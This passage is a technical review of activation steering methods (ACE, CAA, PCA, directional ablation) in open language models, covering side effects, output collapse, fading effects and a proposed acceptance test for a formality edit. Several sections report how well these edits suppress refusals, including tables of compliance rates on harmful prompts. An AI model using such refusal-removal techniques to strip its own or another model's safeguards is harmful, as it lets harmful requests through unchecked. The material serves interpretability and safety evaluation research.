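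Negative ratios are even harder to compare. If steering makes the target score worse, larger side effects bring the ratio closer to zero, which makes the result look better. For example, an effectiveness of −0.02 gives a ratio of −1 with an entanglement of 0.02, but −0.2 with an entanglement of 0.10. ACE's ratio of −0.96 for hallucination in Gemma therefore doesn't show that it did more damage than ablation, which had a ratio of −0.66.

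Squaring the changes also hides whether they are good or bad. Siu and colleagues separated the two and found that harmful changes accounted for 84% of the total, excluding political views, where neither direction counts as harm. The next table shows the entanglement from steering refusal, averaged over methods and models, in percentage points.

| Other behaviours | Entanglement | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
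| Social behaviours, such as flattery | 12.9 | 99% |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 92% |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Bias | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |

Steering Llama towards better moral judgements also had unexpected effects. ACE and CAA both made it contradict supplied texts less often, but also made it more biased and more likely to invent facts. Setting a level instead of adding a fixed amount evidently did not prevent these changes.

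Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which applies an edit only when a prompt's activations resemble a chosen reference vector. For refusal, it was as effective as a search without the KL filter, and its side effects were close to those of the standard procedure. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions that were not supposed to trigger the edit.

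### Why CAA did so badly on refusal

CAA suppressed refusals on only 1–4% of validation prompts, compared with 54–65% for ACE. This gap would be strong evidence for ACE if the edit were the only difference, but Siu and colleagues also fitted the two methods on different data and used them to edit different tokens, as described earlier.

CAA uses multiple-choice questions about whether an instruction is harmful, with "Yes" and "No" as lettered answers. The resulting vector reflects the answers to these questions, which may have little to do with refusing the instruction.

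The search for a strength also put CAA at a disadvantage. It scaled CAA's vector to a length of at most 3, which may be small compared with the distance between the class means, while ACE moves each activation all the way to the r− level. The search selected a negative multiple of the vector for Gemma and positive ones for Llama and Qwen, although the sign should be the same for all three, which suggests that it found no useful strength.

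PCA is a better test of addition because it uses the same prompts and edits the same tokens as ACE. On Llama, it suppressed 7% of refusals in validation with the KL filter and 52% without it. ACE suppressed 65% and passed the filter. Addition could therefore have a large effect on Llama, but only at settings that changed the answers to ordinary instructions too much. On Gemma and Qwen, PCA stayed at 2% even without the filter.

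Part of ACE's advantage here probably comes from the form of the edit. The r− for refusal is the average over ordinary instructions, and the filter uses ordinary instructions from the same source. At alpha = 0, ACE leaves their average level almost unchanged and moves only the harmful prompts far. Adding a constant vector that lowers harmful prompts by one class gap also lowers ordinary ones by the same amount. ACE should therefore have fewer side effects whenever the target is the level that most inputs already have. At alpha = 1 it would lose this advantage, because most inputs would have to move.

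### An experiment that isolates the edit

A fair test would give both methods the same r and change only how they use it. For formality, it could work as follows.

1. Fit one r and one r− from matched prompts in the format the model will see in use. Give them to both methods, at the same layer and tokens.
2. Collect new prompts that make the same requests in slangy and formal versions.
3. Run ACE at alphas from −0.5 to 1.5, and vector addition at coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, without rescaling r.
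4. Pair the settings that give the same average level after the edit.
5. For each pair, compare the gap in formality between replies to slangy and formal prompts, the fluency of the replies, and the change in answers to unrelated questions.
6. Report every layer tested, in several models, so that neither method benefits from a lucky choice.

For example, if slangy prompts start at level 0.2 and formal prompts at 0.8, the counterpart to ACE at alpha = 1 is adding 0.5 times r. A difference in evenness or fluency would then come from the form of the edit.

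A useful third condition is to ablate r and then add a multiple of it. The results should match ACE's exactly once the scale is shifted by r·r−/|r|², so a mismatch would point to a mistake in the code. Refitting both edits from multiple-choice questions, or restricting both to the tokens after the prompt, would then show how much of CAA's poor result on refusal came from those choices.

### Directional ablation as the closer rival

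Directional ablation, like ACE, removes differences along r, and the two often produce similar results. *COSMIC* compares them by counting how many of 512 harmful test prompts each model complied with after each edit.

| Model | Ablation | ACE, alpha = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% | 53% |
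| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 78% |

Ablation and ACE each had the larger effect on three models. Excluding Gemma-2-27B, where the search picked layer 0 for ablation too, ablation averaged 75% and ACE 76%. Gemma-2-9B is again the most informative case, because both directions came from the same token position and neighbouring layers. ACE's effect there was 31 points larger, even though it edited one layer and ablation edited all of them.

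In Siu and colleagues' validation data, ablation suppressed more refusals than ACE (80% versus 65% on Llama, and 78% versus 61% on Qwen). ACE's higher ratios must therefore come from smaller side effects. Dividing the validation results by the ratios gives entanglement of roughly 8 points for ACE and 12 for ablation on Llama, and 6 and 17 on Qwen. On Gemma, ablation failed the KL filter at every layer tested, while ACE passed.

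This is consistent with the offset keeping ordinary activations near their usual values. But ACE also edits only one layer, while ablation edits all of them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. For bias, ablation had the better ratio in all three models.

*COSMIC* found the opposite pattern on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Averaged over eight models, accuracy fell by 4.3 points with ACE and 2.2 with ablation, and the drop was larger with ACE on five of the eight. Neither method consistently changed performance on two reasoning tests. The methods also differed in how strongly they suppressed refusal, so a smaller drop in accuracy may only reflect a weaker edit.

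### Prompting

None of these three studies compares ACE with instructing the model in the prompt. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with several steering methods, including CAA but not ACE, on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One test required replies to follow rules such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. The vectors came from prompts with and without the written rule, and the steered models had to follow the rule without seeing it in the prompt.

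| Model | Written instruction | CAA | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 26.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.9% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

In this test, no steering method made a model end its reply with a required sentence. An exact sentence is much harder than a general tone to encode in a single direction, so the test probably understates how well steering would work for formality.

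Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had found a similar gap for broader concepts. Prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 on the benchmark's combined measure, and adding the difference in means scored 0.239. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, and chose the steering strength separately for each concept.

Cai and colleagues found that steering sometimes worked better than prompting. The best steering method did slightly better on conversations that required using software tools several times, although the highest success rate was only 10.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, a written instruction lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81.4% to 79.3%, while the best steering method raised it to 84.3%. Prompting was again far better at shortening the model's reasoning, cutting its length by 41.5% on Qwen, compared with 3.2% for CAA.

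For a formality edit, the obvious baseline is an instruction such as "Reply formally", which needs no fitting data and no access to the model's activations. A test of ACE should include this baseline and check whether it produces equally formal replies to slangy and formal prompts.

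## How the edit goes wrong and how to detect it

Users of ACE are likely to run into four problems: the edit has no effect, the output collapses, the edit changes answers unrelated to the concept, or the effect fades as an answer gets longer. Each problem has several possible causes, but a few quick measurements usually narrow down the causes.

### No effect

If alpha = 0 and alpha = 1 produce identical text, the edit probably isn't running. Software for serving models often stores the activations of prompts it has already processed, and the hook doesn't run when they are reused. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo switched this caching off so that nothing could bypass the hook. You can check whether the edit is running by recording some activations just after the edited layer. Each should be at level alpha along r, apart from rounding error.

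If the levels are right but the text barely changes, later layers are probably not using the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) investigated this in Gemma-2-2B by converting steering directions into scores for each token in the vocabulary. With the direction for continents, the intended token ranked third out of about 256,000, and steering raised its probability by about 20 percentage points. With the direction for odd and even numbers, "odd" ranked 13,440th, and steering had almost no effect. At the middle layer, steering did almost nothing or had the opposite effect for every group of concepts, so the middle is not always a safe place to start. These tests measured only single tokens, and a direction for formality could work without favouring any particular word.

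The remedy is to try other layers. If none works, the example sets may be at fault. A vector addition baseline can also fail because it is too weak. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steers verb tense and aspect, found that activation norms grow from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed size that works in an early layer may be too small in a later one. Alpha adjusts for this because it is measured in units of the gap between the classes.

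### Collapse

Collapsed output repeats phrases, breaks into fragments or never ends. A length limit can hide endless answers by cutting them off. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested CAA and found that 12 of 288 sets of three answers contained one that was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1.

The edit usually goes wrong because it moves activations to values that never occur on natural text. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), this drift grows with steering strength and as edits accumulate over many tokens.

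Dang and Ngo derive when directional ablation at the last layer makes the same few tokens score highest at every step. Ablation there adds a fixed pattern of scores across the vocabulary, multiplied by the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. The failure occurs when these added scores vary more across the vocabulary than the model's own scores do.

One experiment tested three edits on eight models, using six samples of fitting examples for each edit and model. The added scores varied more than the model's own scores in only 6 of the 144 combinations. All six were plain ablation on Gemma-2-9B, where half the answers collapsed. The average collapse rate in the other 138 was 0.6%. Adding ACE's offset cut the rate on Gemma-2-9B to 1%, which is stronger evidence that the offset prevents collapse than the single recurrent-model example.

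The first remedy is to bring alpha back within the range of the examples, and the second is to change the layer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* also restores each activation's original length and penalizes repeated words. With ACE, restoring the length changes the component that the edit just set. A repetition penalty may hide the collapse without removing its cause.

Both ends of the scale are worth testing, because *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering two models towards extreme personas damaged coherence at lower strengths than steering them towards neutral behaviour did.

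Long conversations should be tested separately. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared adding a fixed vector with moving activations that fall below a boundary to a set level. Over ten turns of emotional support from Llama-3.3-70B, coherence declined with addition but held steady with the set level. Addition also made the model reuse more of its earlier sentences. Unedited models also repeat themselves more as a conversation goes on, so edited and unedited models need to be compared at the same turn. The result is encouraging for ACE, although ACE also edits activations above the boundary.

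### Changes to unrelated text

An edit for formality should not change the answer to a sum. If it does, ordinary text may have a different level of the concept than the researcher assumed. In the study just described, neutral text on Llama fell near or below the boundary for honesty, so the method edited it as if it were dishonest, which reduced the model's general ability. Measuring the average level of unrelated prompts before steering would reveal this problem. Steering can also affect other behaviours that share the direction. *SteeringSafety* measured this entanglement.

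Damage tends to be greater on prompts unlike the fitting examples. Yang and colleagues fitted vector addition on English and tested it on Gemma-2-2B in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The gain in concept strength stayed at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Testing only on English prompts would have missed more than half of that damage.

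### The component that all activations share

Activations tend to cluster far from the origin, in roughly the same direction. Dang and Ngo show that when a concept direction overlaps this shared direction, ordinary text also produces activations along the concept direction.

Let c be the unit vector along r−, and let u be r scaled to length 1. Their overlap is ω = u·c, which one can take as positive. Then u splits into

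u = ωc + √(1 − ω²) w

where w is a unit vector perpendicular to c, the centred direction. Write s(v) = c·v for how far an activation extends in the shared direction, and s̄ for the average of s over text without the concept. Directional ablation removes this much along u:

u·v = ω s(v) + √(1 − ω²) w·v

On text without the concept, the second term averages zero but the first averages ωs̄, which can be large. At alpha = 0, ACE removes

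u·(v − r−) = ω(s(v) − s̄) + √(1 − ω²) w·v

This averages zero, so ACE leaves the average of ordinary text alone. Its variance over ordinary text, however, is

ω² Var(s) + (1 − ω²) Var(w·v) + 2ω√(1 − ω²) Cov(s, w·v)

Ablation has the same variance, because subtracting a constant doesn't change variance. ACE therefore still treats ordinary variation in s as variation in the concept. An edit along w instead of u removes only w·v, which doesn't depend on s.

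In an invented model, the first number in each activation tracks formality and the second is always near 100. Casual texts average (0, 100) and formal texts average (3, 104), so r is (3, 4), c is (0, 1) and w is (1, 0). The table shows two equally casual texts that differ only in the second number.

| Edit | (0, 95) becomes | (0, 105) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | (−45.6, 34.2) | (−50.4, 37.8) |
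| ACE, alpha = 0 | (2.4, 98.2) | (−2.4, 101.8) |
| ACE along the centred direction, alpha = 0 | (0, 95) | (0, 105) |

ACE avoids ablation's huge shift, but in the first number it moves one casual text most of the way to the formal average and the other in the opposite direction. The centred version changes neither text.

Replacing r with r − (c·r)c centres the direction, the same correction as for a known topic direction. The offset is then zero, so ablation and ACE at alpha = 0 are the same edit.

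Centring shrinks the distance between the class means along the direction from |r| to |r|√(1 − ω²), and a difference of ω|r| along c survives the edit. The edit therefore no longer makes the class means equal, and a linear readout can still separate the classes. If that difference is part of how the model represents the concept, centring will make standardization worse.

### How much ordinary text changes

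Dang and Ngo compared the edits on 100 everyday instructions they had not used for fitting. They counted an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50% similar to the unedited answer.

| Model | Overlap ω | Ablation | With ACE's offset | Centred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59.2% | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30.2% | 29.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 35.2% | 41.0% | 33.8% |
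| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 67.5% | 55.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 87.5% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 45.8% | 72.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73.2% | 72.2% | 32.8% |

On the three models with the highest overlap, the share of answers rewritten was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with the offset than with the centred direction. Gemma-2-2B had nearly as much overlap as Llama-3.1-8B but showed no such difference.

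Adding the offset also rewrote far more than plain ablation did on both Llama models, which the variance formula can't explain. A likely reason is that the offset was computed from the last prompt token but applied to every generated token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine similarity between ordinary activations and r was −0.21 at the last prompt token, and the offset was wrong by 0.21 on generated tokens. The average on generated tokens must therefore have been about zero, so ablation was already centred there and the offset moved activations away from the average.

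Another measurement distinguishes between the two faults. It divides the average response to prompts that show the behaviour by the average size of the response to ordinary generated text, so a higher ratio is better.

| Model | Offset from the last prompt token | Offset from generated tokens | Centred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 14.8 | 28.3 |
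| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

Refitting the offset on generated tokens made a large difference on Llama, and centring the direction nearly doubled the ratio again. So the gap of 39 to 46 points probably overstates the harm from the shared component alone.

An edit can rewrite an answer without making it worse. Dang and Ngo had a language model compare the edited and unedited answers in both orders, and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and edit, the edited answers' win and loss rates were within 10 percentage points of each other. The exception was the offset on Gemma-2-9B, where the edited answers lost 28% of comparisons and won 4.5%.

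All these tests edited the last layer, whose output goes only to the final rescaling and the vocabulary scores. ACE normally edits a middle layer, and Dang and Ngo make no claim about edits there. The algebra holds at any layer, but the overlap and the damage may differ. Both also depend on the concept. In Qwen2.5-3B, the overlap was 0.13 for refusal and 0.33 for happiness. Computing ω for one's own r takes a single dot product. If ω is above about 0.3, it makes sense to test the centred direction as well as r.

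### An effect that fades

A reply may open formally and end in slang. An average rating for the whole reply can hide this, so it is better to rate the beginning, middle and end separately.

The effect of steering does not always fade over a long answer. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. On 120 problems with up to 6,144 tokens each, the effect was as strong at the end as at the start. A random vector did not produce the effect, so it depended on the vector's direction and not merely on the disturbance. The edits covered only 3–5% of tokens. *VERS* also reran the same text with and without the edits and found that the stored activations had very little influence on later tokens.

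Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that an effect can also outlast the edit. They steered only a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, editing even one token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to general ability. Steering a short span also worked for the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning, presumably because early words set a pattern that the model continues. They did not test ACE, but a shorter span is worth trying when an edit works but damages unrelated answers.

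If an effect fades, the first things to check are whether the hook runs on generated tokens and whether the offset suits them. The next thing to check is the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of steered answers in which it started the answer over rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. An instruction to match the customer's tone could likewise work against a formality edit.

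Some recovery is a response to the off-topic text itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time. They counted only explicit restarts, so their figures would not include a gradual return to slang.

### Fewer emotional words, same emotion

Dang and Ngo also tried to remove happiness, sadness, anger and fear from stories. They fitted a direction for each emotion by comparing 120 stories that implied it without naming it to stories about the other three. They then asked three models to write stories on 40 new topics, with a main character who felt the emotion. Another language model chose the character's main emotion from a list.

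At normal strength, the three edits, including the one with ACE's offset, cut emotional vocabulary by 17% on average, but the share of stories that the judge assigned to the requested emotion fell by 2.9 percentage points. The next table gives results for stronger edits along the centred direction, averaged over happiness, sadness and fear. The first column gives the level on ACE's scale to which the edit moves the average emotional text.

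| Level after the edit | Change in emotional words | Change in judged emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24% | −3.6 points |
| −1 | −43% | −10.8 points |
| −2 | −60% | −19.2 points |

At level −2, the edit also rewrote 53–62% of unrelated answers. The judge chose the right emotion for only 66% of labelled stories, so its errors may have hidden part of the change. But they are unlikely to account for such a large difference between words and emotion.

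In the clearest example, the anger direction mainly affected closing quotation marks, because angry characters in the fitting stories shouted. Removing the direction removed dialogue, and the narration expressed the anger instead. In Qwen2.5-7B, angry words became more frequent.

A model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, but a story conveys sadness through events, descriptions and pace. Suppressing "melancholy" leaves many other ways to write a sad story. The prompt also included a request for the emotion, and an edit after the last layer can change the next word but not the processing that led up to it. A middle-layer edit may work better because it can affect the processing in later layers.

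Formality is spread across a text too. An edit could remove "hey" and "gonna" but leave the sentences chatty, so counting slang would overstate the edit's success.

### What automatic scores miss

A judge that checks for only one property may label incoherent text arbitrarily. Dang and Ngo ran two standard safety classifiers on the same 120 collapsed outputs from Gemma-2-9B. One labelled 1.7% of them harmful and the other 98.3%, although their labels agreed on fluent text. With the second classifier, this created a 46-point difference between two edits, which disappeared once collapsed outputs no longer counted as successes.

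A formality judge could fail in the same way, for instance by giving a high score to "Dear Sir" repeated fifty times. Testing the judge on collapsed text before using it would reveal this problem. Collapsed outputs also need to be counted separately. Dang and Ngo flag an output of at least 200 bytes if the compression program zlib shrinks it to less than 20% of its length, whereas normal prose of that length shrinks to 40–60%. This test catches repetition but not a jumble of digits and word fragments, which compresses poorly, so a fluency rating has to cover that case.

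Multiple-choice tests have a different limitation, which is that they don't measure changes in the model's writing. In the same experiments, no edit changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 0.7 points, yet plain ablation rewrote 88% of Gemma-2-2B's free-text answers. The model's choice on a multiple-choice question depends only on which of four letters scores highest, and that can stay the same while most of its prose changes. Few of the rewrites were clearly worse, so the stable scores may accurately reflect the model's knowledge.

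*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) had argued that multiple-choice scores don't capture open-ended writing. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, for example, CAA raised and lowered flattery in free text as intended, but steering hallucination either up or down raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

### An acceptance test for formality

The test needs 200 new requests, each in a slangy and a formal version, and 200 prompts whose answers shouldn't depend on tone, such as sums and factual questions. Some prompts should call for long replies, and some should come from the least familiar kind of user the company expects. The company fixes the layer, the token positions, the intended alpha and the pass limits before anyone looks at these prompts.

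It then runs the model under these conditions:

- no edit
- ACE at alpha = 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25
- vector addition with the same r, at coefficients that give the same average levels
- a written instruction to reply formally or casually
- a random direction that moves activations as far on average as ACE does

The limits below assume that alpha = 1 is the intended setting. They are a reasonable starting point, not an established standard.

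| Check | Pass limit |
|---|---|
| Formality, rated from 0 to 100 | At least 75 for both kinds of prompt at alpha = 1, and at most 35 at alpha = 0 |
| Evenness at alpha = 1 | Slangy and formal prompts differ by at most 5 points, and by less than with vector addition |
| Stability | Ratings at alpha = 0.75 and 1.25 are within 5 points of those at 1 |
| Collapse | At most 1% of replies, including any that never end |
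| Fluency, rated from 0 to 2 | At most 0.1 below the unedited model |
| Fading | The last third of long replies is within 5 points of the first third |
| Unrelated answers | At most 2 points fewer correct, and losses exceed wins by at most 5 points in blind comparisons |

The stability check follows Ding and colleagues, who choose a strength in a stable region over one at an isolated peak when the two score almost equally. The results at alpha = 0.5 show whether intermediate settings are usable, and they need a pass limit only if someone plans to use those settings.

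If ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error on the difference between slangy and formal prompts is about 3 points. Even if none of the 400 replies collapses, the true collapse rate could be as high as about 0.75%. The checks on unrelated answers are less precise, so a result close to the limit needs more prompts. Someone should also read a sample of replies from every condition without knowing which condition each reply came from.

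The written instruction is the baseline most likely to make the edit unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found that any activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall, though they did not test ACE. If the instruction passes every check, including evenness, the company has no reason to maintain an edit. If only vector addition fails on evenness, ACE is working as designed.
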